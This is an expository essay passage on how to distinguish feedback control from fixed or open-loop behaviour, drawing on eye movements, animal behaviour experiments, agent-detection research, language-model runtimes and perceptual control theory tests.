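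A program can also improve an open-loop machine without a person's involvement. Suppose the paperclip machine runs all day without feedback, and every night a program adjusts its settings according to how many good paperclips it made. Over a month, the machine and the program together learn from results. A rule that covered only the machine would miss this learning. A rule against feedback in general would be too broad because, as another commenter pointed out, factories have used neural networks in closed-loop controllers since the 1990s.

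### Feedback between attempts

The human eye works rather like the paperclip machine with its nightly adjustment. When people look from one thing to another, their eyes jump in a movement called a saccade, which usually takes less than a tenth of a second. This is too fast for vision to guide the eye during the jump. The brain has to judge where the target is and send a suitable command, so a single saccade is feedforward control, like the snake's strike. (The brain may still adjust the movement using a copy of its own command, but that does not tell it where the eye has actually landed.)

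Saccades nevertheless stay accurate for decades while the muscles change with age, because an error in one jump changes the commands for later ones. Researchers can show this by moving the target slightly while the eye is moving, when people seldom notice. At first the eye lands where the target was and needs a second, smaller jump. After enough trials, the first jump lands closer to where the target will be. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026), which compares AI systems with brains, attributes this general kind of error-driven calibration to circuits in the cerebellum.

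Suppose, with invented numbers, that a weakened muscle produces only 80 percent of the movement the brain commands. If a target is 10 degrees away, the eye moves 8 degrees and misses by 2. If the brain adds a tenth of each miss to its next command, the error shrinks by 8 percent with each jump, to about 0.9 degrees after ten corrections and 0.4 after twenty. This is the same rule the integral controller used to adjust the furnace once an hour, but the brain applies it once per jump and still cannot correct a jump that is under way.

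Reflexes can result from feedback over a far longer period. People blink when something comes close to their eyes, which protects the eyes before any harm is done. They also blink when trying to put in eye drops. Practice helps a little, but the reflex is largely inherited. Ancestors who blinked in time presumably kept their sight more often and left more descendants. If people needed eye drops to survive, a population might blink less at them after many generations, even if no individual learned to.

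The essay *Optimisation* separates behaviour guided by predictions about an outcome from behaviour selected because it achieved the outcome. One of its examples of selection is antibiotic resistance in bacteria. If a drug kills all but ten of a billion bacteria, the descendants of those ten can fill the flask again, and the same drug will then have little effect. The population changes in response to the drug even if no individual bacterium changes its behaviour. According to the essay, everything that optimises by prediction originally came from a process of selection.

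The feedback in these cases differs in when it acts and what it changes. A thermostat's feedback changes the furnace's output within minutes. The feedback behind a saccade changes the command for the next one, and the feedback behind a reflex changes which genes are common. An observer who watches too briefly will see only fixed behaviour.

### Systems that would adapt

Timescale also matters in *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), which defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to fit a pipe exactly stops the water very well, but it would not change if the pipe were wider.

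Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. There is cheese on the right with probability 0.9, and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the side it chooses with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. If it chooses the right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7,

compared with 0.3 if it chooses the left. If experimenters start putting the cheese on the left nine times out of ten, these figures swap, and a mouse that learns from repeated trials will start choosing the left. The same happens if the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the wrong side. The mouse's policy therefore depends on how its actions affect the world.

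In a further experiment, the mouse gets the cheese equally often wherever it ends up. Changes in the ice then no longer affect its choice, which shows that it cares about its position only as a means of getting cheese. Kenton and colleagues present an algorithm that uses such experiments to find which variables are decisions and which are goals. They prove that the algorithm is correct under certain assumptions, including that every agent responds optimally to every change.

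The changes have to last long enough for the system to adapt. If the ice melts on a single trial without warning, the mouse can only make its usual choice, and this does not count against it. The test is for a change of policy between trials, not a change of action within one.

A thermostat does not change its policy when the effects of its actions change. If somebody replaces its heater with a cooler, it still switches the machine on whenever the room is too cold, which now makes the room colder. With a weak furnace, the thermostat leaves the heat on for longer, but it is still following the same policy.

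The thermostat does count as an agent when the system also includes the process that created it, because a designer who knew that the machine would be a cooler would have made the thermostat switch it on when the room was too warm. Kenton and colleagues say the same about reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. The training process is an agent because it would produce a different policy in a different environment, but the finished policy generally is not, because it no longer changes. They think that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

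By this test, the car that plans its own route is an agent even though it cannot see the road as it drives, because it would choose different turns if somebody told its computer before the journey that the bridge was closed. The engineer's car is an agent only together with the engineer. The test also sensibly counts the woman who leaves her house to her daughter as an agent. She will never see the will carried out, but she would find another witness if she knew the law required one.

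However, including the creator makes the test easy to pass. A bottle cap and its designer pass together, because the designer would have made the cap larger for a wider bottle. Even the rock passes if a plumber searched for one that fitted the pipe. Passing also doesn't mean that anything will correct a mistake. If the thermostat's designer died forty years ago, it is still true that the designer would have built it differently for a cooler, but nobody is going to rebuild it now. By contrast, a manufacturer that collects complaints and redesigns its products every year does respond to the results. Kenton and colleagues' test does not separate these two cases, because it depends only on what the policy would have been if the world had been different.

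The result can also depend on what counts as one trial. The integral controller adjusts the furnace once an hour. If each hour is a separate trial, the policy is the furnace setting for that hour, which adapts when the furnace becomes weaker. If the whole winter is one trial, the policy is the rule that changes the setting, and that rule never adapts. Similarly, the circuits that aim saccades seem to be an agent if each jump is a trial, although most people would not call them one.

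Kenton and colleagues accept that their results depend on how an observer describes the system. If the observer leaves the mouse's choice out of the list of variables, the algorithm treats the mouse's position as the decision. Some learning programs have one part that chooses actions and another that predicts how much reward those actions will bring. Such a program contains two agents when described in detail and one when described more coarsely. Kenton and colleagues regard both descriptions as accurate.

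### A language model and the software around it

Where to draw the boundary is a practical question for AI systems built on language models. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* divides these systems into a trained model that produces text and a runtime, the ordinary software that acts on that text. The term "Cartesian cut" comes from Descartes' division between mind and body, but the comparison is only about engineering.

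Suppose somebody asks such a system to fix an error in a program. The model writes a correction and a request to run the tests. The runtime runs the tests, and if one still fails, it adds the error message to the text it sends to the model. The model then writes another correction. This continues until the tests pass or the runtime reaches its limit on attempts.

Without the runtime, the model would have answered once and received no information about whether the correction worked. It reads its own earlier words as it writes, but they do not show the correction's results. A model could write a page of confident text about a correction that fails immediately. The runtime completes the feedback loop, much as the room does for a thermostat. The same model can be used with or without the runtime, but only the larger system that includes the runtime corrects its errors by observing what happened.

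In many such systems, the runtime also decides which tools the model can use, what it can remember, when to retry and when to stop. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* calls this exogenous control. It makes a system easier to monitor and restrict, but a small change in how the runtime presents information can alter the system's behaviour considerably. Control is endogenous when the model makes these decisions itself. Developers increasingly train models on the results of long series of tool uses, which may teach them when to retry or give up. The paper therefore predicts that control will keep moving into the model, even where the runtime still carries out every action.

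Training of this kind adds feedback on a longer timescale, because the results of earlier attempts change the model. Once the model is in use, its weights are usually fixed, and results affect only the text it receives. By Kenton and colleagues' test, the training process would be an agent, and the finished model might seem not to be one, like the frozen policy in their example.

A language model can respond to a change that is only described to it. If its instructions say that the command for deleting a file now makes a copy instead, a capable model may stop using that command to free up space. Its policy has adapted if "policy" means its method for tidying a disk, but not if it means the rule that maps every possible text to a response.

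## Tests that tell error correction from fixed behaviour

When nothing unexpected happens, a timer and a thermostat can run a furnace in the same way. Opening a window shows which one is controlling the furnace, because only the thermostat responds. Biologists and psychologists have used similar disturbances to test animals and people, but their results have often been harder to interpret.

### Four ways to interfere

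An experimenter can knock a system off course while it is acting, for example by pushing a moving car sideways. If the car returns to its route, something has corrected the error, which could be a controller with a sensor or the shape of the road.

Disabling the sensor shows whether the correction depends on information. If somebody jams a thermostat's thermometer at 18°C, the furnace stops responding to the room's temperature. A ball in a valley rolls back to the bottom without any sensor.

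A harder test is to change how actions affect the world. A thermostat fails this test if somebody swaps its heater for a cooler, but a system that learns from its results may find a new response. Macfarlane's rats, which had learned to swim to food, passed a milder version when they had to wade instead. According to *Adapted Behavior as the Control of Perception*, they must have learned where the food was, not just a series of responses.

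The experimenter can also move the target. If the system's behaviour changes to follow it, information or a force from the target is still reaching the system. If not, the system's course may have been fixed earlier, or the system may never have had information about the target.

The table gives the results to expect when the interference comes after the system has started to act.

| | Push it off course | Remove its sensor | Reverse the effect of its actions | Move its target |
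|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car on a fixed route | Stays off course | Has no sensor | Turns the wrong way | Drives to the old place |
| Ball in a valley | Rolls back | Has no sensor | Takes no actions | Follows the lowest point |
| Aimed strike | Misses | Carries on | Misses | Hits the old place |
| Thermostat | Brings the room back | Stops correcting | Drives the temperature away | Moves to the new setting |
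| Replanning car | Returns to its route | Follows its last plan | Leaves the road, unless it can revise its model of the steering | Plans a new route |

No single test in the table distinguishes all five systems. A push distinguishes the fixed-route car and the strike from the other three, but not the ball from the thermostat, since both recover. Removing the sensor distinguishes the ball from the thermostat, but not from the fixed-route car. Only reversing the effect of actions can distinguish the thermostat from the replanning car, and only if the car can learn that its steering has changed.

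Even all four tests together barely distinguish the fixed-route car from the snake's strike. To tell them apart, the experimenter has to interfere before the movement begins. The snake changes its aim if the frog moves just before the strike, but the car makes the same turns even if the experimenter moves its destination just before it sets off.

### A goose without an egg

A greylag goose that sees an egg outside her nest stretches out her neck, hooks her bill over the egg and pulls it back towards her. Because the egg tends to roll off to one side, she also moves her bill from side to side to keep it on course.

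In *Taxis and instinctive behaviour pattern in egg-rolling by the Greylag goose* (1938), Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen reported that when they took away an egg a goose was rolling to her nest, she kept pulling her empty bill all the way back but stopped moving it from side to side. They concluded that the pull is a fixed pattern that runs to its end once it has begun, while the sideways movement is a taxis, meaning a movement that a stimulus, here the moving egg, steers while it is under way.

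On this reading, egg-rolling combines feedback control of one variable with open-loop control of another, like a car that holds its speed with cruise control but follows a hardcoded series of turns.

However, the result does not prove that the pull is open-loop. *Fixed Action Pattern*, an online demonstration that refers readers to a 2002 article by the psychologist Richard Marken, reproduces the goose's behaviour with a feedback controller. The user moves a mouse to keep a cursor on a target, until the program suddenly disconnects the mouse. For some time afterwards, both the user and a simulated controller continue the movements that would have kept the cursor on target.

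The same could be true of the goose if she is controlling the pressure of the egg against her bill. When the egg vanishes, the pressure drops to zero and the error is as large as it can be, so a feedback controller would go on pulling. It would not move sideways, because nothing is slipping to either side. Both explanations therefore predict what Lorenz and Tinbergen saw.

Taking the egg away is a weak test because it removes the outcome and the goose's information about it at the same time. A more revealing test would leave the egg in place and press it gently against the bill during the pull. A goose that controls the pressure should ease off, while a fixed pull should continue as before.

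Geese also correct errors more slowly, between pulls. If the egg rolls away, the goose returns to the nest, sees the egg still outside and repeats the whole movement. In northern Canada, observers watched a snow goose fail thirteen times in ten minutes to roll an egg over the 12-centimetre lip of her nest. The next day the egg was inside. Even if each pull was fixed, whether she tried again depended on where the egg was.

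### The digger wasp

Philosophers and cognitive scientists often cite the digger wasp *Sphex* as an example of behaviour that only looks intelligent. The female paralyses a cricket to feed her young, drags it to her burrow and leaves it at the entrance while she goes inside, apparently to check the burrow. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches away while she is inside, she brings it back to the entrance and goes in again. In the usual version of the story, she will repeat this indefinitely, and one wasp did so forty times. Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for such behaviour, and Daniel Dennett used it to discuss free will.

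*The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) traces the example to the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who reported the forty repetitions in 1879. Every wasp he tested in that colony behaved the same way. But in a colony some distance away, the wasps began to drag the cricket straight in, some after only two or three trials. A third colony behaved like the first. Fabre treated the wasps that changed their behaviour as exceptions, and most people who retold the story left them out.

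Later observers also got mixed results. The American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham tested one wasp on several days, and each time she gave up the visit after four to seven repetitions. The popular version probably comes from a book that describes this result in the same paragraph as Fabre's. In the 1930s and 1940s, the Dutch ethologist Gerard Baerends found up to twenty repetitions in a related wasp that hunts caterpillars. In 1959, Walter Teschner found no more than three or four in another species of the same genus.

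In the largest test that Keijzer describes, from 1985, Jane Brockmann tested 31 wasps, moving each wasp's prey to as many as fifteen places in random order, between 2 and 8 centimetres from the burrow. Twelve wasps repeated the visit to the burrow all fifteen times, ten broke the loop by dragging the prey in, five gave up looking for it, and four did not finish for other reasons. When she retested fourteen wasps, four stayed in the loop and five escaped.

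The repetition is real and fairly common, but not every wasp repeats the visit endlessly. Brockmann's twelve persistent wasps might also have given up if the trials had continued past the fifteenth.

A wasp in the loop still corrects errors. Each time the experimenter moves the cricket, the wasp brings it back, so she passes the displacement test. The order of her steps is fixed, but even that may be useful, because some of Teschner's wasps used the visit to turn round inside the burrow so that they could come out head first and seize the caterpillar. Brockmann thought the repeated visits were almost certainly an adaptation to prey that can easily get stuck in the burrow.

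On sandy slopes, caterpillars slide downhill, so the displacement happens without an experimenter. One of Teschner's wasps lost her caterpillar this way six times. On the seventh attempt, she gripped it in the middle instead of at the front, dragged it to a point above the burrow, turned round while holding it back with her legs, and pulled it in.

A test for error correction can mislead if the experimenter intervenes at the wrong time. Baerends and his future wife studied wasps that feed several larvae in separate burrows for days, and that visit each burrow without food before bringing more. By changing the number of caterpillars in artificial plaster nests, they found that a wasp checks the larva and its remaining food on this visit, and that what she finds affects how much she brings for the rest of the day and even into the next. An experimenter who changed the nest's contents just after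 this visit might therefore see no response for hours and wrongly conclude that the wasp was following a fixed routine.

### An arm that returns by itself

A system that returns after a push may still not be using feedback control. In the late 1970s, Andres Polit and Emilio Bizzi trained three monkeys to point the forearm at a target without seeing the arm, and to hold it there for about a second. The experimenters sometimes displaced the forearm unexpectedly just before it began to move, and it still reached the target accurately.

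Ordinary feedback could explain this result as long as the monkeys could feel where their arms were. Polit and Bizzi then cut the nerve roots that carry sensation from the arm to the spinal cord, so that no information about the displacement could reach the brain. The arm still reached the target from the displaced position.

Muscles can produce this effect because they behave partly like springs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one muscle pulls the elbow towards 0° with a strength of 2 units per degree, and the opposing muscle pulls it towards 100° with a strength of 3 units per degree. At an angle of θ, the two pulls balance when

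2θ = 3(100 − θ), which gives θ = 60°.

If somebody pushes the elbow to 50°, one muscle pulls with 100 units of force and the other with 150. The difference moves the elbow back towards its resting angle of 60°. The brain only has to set the strengths of the two muscles in advance. Raising them from 2 and 3 to 4 and 6 would keep the same resting angle but double the force that resists a push.

In effect, the brain sets a resting position and lets the arm settle into it. A displacement test alone cannot distinguish such an arm from one under feedback control, because even a policy that receives no sensory feedback could bring the arm to the same place from many starting positions.

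Recording muscle activity as well as arm movement would help distinguish error correction from springiness. If springiness alone produces the arm's response to a push, the signals to the muscles stay the same afterwards, whereas a controller that detects the error would change them.

Polit and Bizzi suggested that sensation plays a major part in updating and adjusting the brain's commands. Later experiments on monkeys indicated that the resting position moves gradually towards the target instead of jumping there.

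Researchers still dispute how far the idea applies to ordinary movement. *The equilibrium point hypothesis revisited*, a critique of the theory that grew from such findings, cites corrections that begin in under 100 milliseconds and depend on what the person is trying to do. A spring with fixed settings would pull the arm back in the same way whatever the person's goal. The theory can account for these corrections if the brain keeps changing the resting position during the movement. But the brain would then have to plan the path, which the theory was meant to make unnecessary.

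*Control of wrist movement in deafferented man*, a study of a man known as IW who had lost sensation from his limbs, also suggests that the springiness of muscles is not always enough to bring a limb to its target. The experimenters asked IW to move his wrist directly to one of four angles, spread over about 27 degrees. He could not see his wrist and did not know where it started. He often failed to make a single direct movement, and he missed by an average of 8.58°, compared with about 5.2° when he had not been told to move directly. The experimenters suspected that he relied on moving to a central angle first and then to the target. He would not have needed this detour if setting his muscles for the final angle had been enough.

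### Several interventions in one experiment

*Rapid Online Corrections for Proprioceptive and Visual Perturbations Recruit Similar Circuits* describes an experiment that combines most of the interventions in the table. Two monkeys, each with an arm in a robotic exoskeleton, learned to reach sideways to a target 8 or 10 centimetres away. To earn water, they had to reach the target within 1.4 seconds and stay there for half a second. A white cursor showed where the hand was.

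On random trials, the robot pushed the monkey's arm, the target jumped to a new place, or the cursor jumped while the hand stayed on course. The trials were random so that the monkeys could not prepare. On some trials, the cursor also disappeared for 200 milliseconds once the hand had moved 2 centimetres.

The cursor jump is especially useful because it creates a false error without touching the arm. A monkey that steers by sight will push its hand off course to bring the cursor back. Springy muscles alone would not produce this correction, since nothing has moved the arm. According to the paper's title, corrections for errors the monkeys felt and errors they saw involved similar circuits in the primary motor cortex, a brain area that controls movement.

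Earlier recordings from monkeys show that before the hand sets off, cells in the motor cortex are active in a pattern that suits the original target. If the target shifts, either before or during the movement, that activity breaks off and a pattern for the new target replaces it. An aimed strike can therefore change into a different one partway through the reach.

### The test for the controlled variable

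These experimenters chose the target themselves, so they knew what counted as an error. In perceptual control theory, which treats behaviour as the control of perceptions, Powers devised a test to find out which variable a person or animal is controlling. *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose* illustrates the test with two rubber bands knotted together. The experimenter and a participant each put a finger through one end, and the participant tries to keep the knot over a coin on the table.

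An observer who has not heard the instructions could guess that the participant is controlling the position of the knot, then work out how far a disturbance would move the knot if nobody were controlling it. If the bands are equally stretchy, and the experimenter's finger moves 10 centimetres away while the participant's stays still, the knot should move 5 centimetres.

The experimenter then pulls slowly, and the observer compares the knot's movement with the prediction. If the knot moves only half a centimetre, because the participant's finger has moved 9 centimetres the other way, the disturbance has had a tenth of the expected effect, the same reduction that a loop gain of 9 gave in the heated room. If the knot moves the full 5 centimetres, the guess was wrong, and the observer has to try another variable.

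A small change in the knot's position does not by itself show error correction, since a knot pinned to the table would not move either. The observer also has to check that the participant's actions cancel the disturbance and depend on perceiving the knot.

An observer watching the two hands might think that the participant is simply copying the experimenter in reverse. To rule this out, the experimenter can hide their own hand behind a large book, leaving the knot and the coin in view. The participant still keeps the knot in place, which shows that they are not using feedforward control based on the sight of the experimenter's hand.

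The observer should then hide the knot too. If the participant is controlling what they see, the resistance should end. It may only weaken, though, because the participant can still feel the rubber band's pull and may respond to that. This step matters because an arm can resist displacement without sensory feedback, as the arms of Polit and Bizzi's monkeys did even after the experimenters had blocked both sight and touch.

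### Finding an intention among three cursors

Powers also wrote a computer version, in which the participant uses a mouse to keep a cursor level with two marks while a disturbance generated by the program pushes it up and down. The participant sees the cursor but not the disturbance. In one run of about thirty seconds, the correlation between the disturbance and the mouse movements was −0.996. (A correlation of −1 means a perfect inverse linear relationship, and 0 means no linear relationship.) The correlation between the cursor and the mouse was only 0.179.

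Surprisingly, the participant's movements closely matched the invisible disturbance and had little to do with the cursor they were looking at. This happened because the cursor's position was the sum of the mouse movement and the disturbance. The participant cancelled nearly all of the disturbance, so only small errors remained visible.

In a further version, the same mouse moves three cursors, each with its own disturbance. The participant secretly chooses one to hold still, and the program identifies it as the cursor with the *weakest* correlation with the mouse. In a typical run, the chosen cursor has a correlation of about 0.10, positive or negative, while the other two have correlations of 0.70 to 0.90.

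An uncontrolled cursor moves by the sum of the mouse movement and an unrelated disturbance, so if the two vary equally, the correlation between cursor and mouse is 1/√2, or about 0.71. For the controlled cursor, the mouse movement and the disturbance nearly cancel, so the cursor's remaining movements correlate only weakly with the mouse's.

Marken turned this into a demonstration called Mind Reading, in which several numbers drift around the screen. The participant chooses one and can use the mouse to hold it still, move it in a circle or write a name with it. If the chosen number is moving too, an observer can hardly tell which one the participant is controlling. The program again picks the number whose movement correlates least with the mouse's.

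This version should be harder for the program. Suppose that the intended movement and all the disturbances vary equally and independently, and that the participant controls the number perfectly. The correlation with the mouse is then about 0.71 for the chosen number and 0.82 for each of the others, a much smaller gap than when the chosen cursor is still. Correlating each number with its own disturbance works better. The result is zero for the chosen number, which moves independently of its disturbance, and about 0.58 for each of the others.

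### Disturbing a throw

The same approach can be tried on actions that seem too fast to correct. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* gave the snake's strike as an example, and the neurobiologist William Calvin has made a similar claim about hammering and throwing. *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose* suggests testing this claim by attaching a wide elastic band to a person's wrist. The person throws a tennis ball underhand at a circle about half a metre across, from about 4.5 metres away. A helper pulls on the band once the throw has begun.

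The chapter reports that the pull affects accuracy much less than its strength would suggest, and concludes that people use feedback control while throwing. But springy muscles would also absorb part of a pull, without any new command from the brain. The chapter gives no measurements of muscle activity or of the size of the effect, so the demonstration does not distinguish between these explanations. It does show that "aimed strike" describes only part of an action. The arm's movement may still be corrected until the ball leaves the hand.

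### What the tests can miss

An observer can test only some of the disturbances that might occur. A thermostat corrects for cold from a window but not for an error in its own thermometer, and a test with windows would never reveal this limit. A disturbance can also be too small or too large for the test to work. A thermostat does not respond to a change too small to reach its switching point. The furnace can warm the room to at most 50 degrees above the outside temperature, so at −35°C outside, the room cannot get above 15°C. Somebody who tried the test only on such a night would find the furnace running at full power whatever they did, and might take the thermostat for a heater with a fixed setting.

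Several variables can also fit the same results. Powers used a game to show how easily this happens. A participant arranges four coins on a table and writes down the condition the arrangement has to meet. The experimenter moves coins, and each time the participant either says "no error" or corrects the arrangement. When the experimenter thinks they know the condition, they must predict three moves the participant will correct and three the participant will accept.

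Suppose that the coins form a square. The condition being maintained might be that they form a square, that they form a square with sides parallel to the table's edges, or only that two of them are ten centimetres apart. The experimenter could test the last possibility by moving one of the other two coins. Moving single coins can't distinguish the first two possibilities, because any such move breaks the square and so violates both conditions. The experimenter would have to turn the whole arrangement by 45 degrees. A guess that has passed every test so far may therefore still be wrong, and the experimenter has to think of the alternative before they can test for it.

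A different problem arises when a system cannot observe whether it has reached its goal. A *Sphex* wasp lays her eggs, closes the burrow and never returns. If somebody then removed the cricket she left for her young, they would starve and she would do nothing about it. The woman who leaves her house to her daughter in her will cannot correct the result either. The displacement test would not distinguish either of them from a car on a fixed route.

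The experimenter can instead change what the system knows before it acts. *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose* suggests such a test for Mr Smith, who may be walking to the shop for a newspaper. Somebody tells him the shop has sold out but a machine in the other direction still has newspapers. If he turns round, he was probably after a newspaper. He has not yet failed to get one, so he is responding to what he was told rather than to an error he has seen.

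This test can separate the result the woman wants from the part of it she can see. Suppose her lawyer tells her the will is perfectly worded, but a new law will give the house to somebody else. If she only wanted a well-worded will, she has one and can leave it alone. If she wants her daughter to have the house, she may give her daughter the house now. Here the test depends on her understanding and believing the lawyer, and a wasp can't be told this kind of news about her young.
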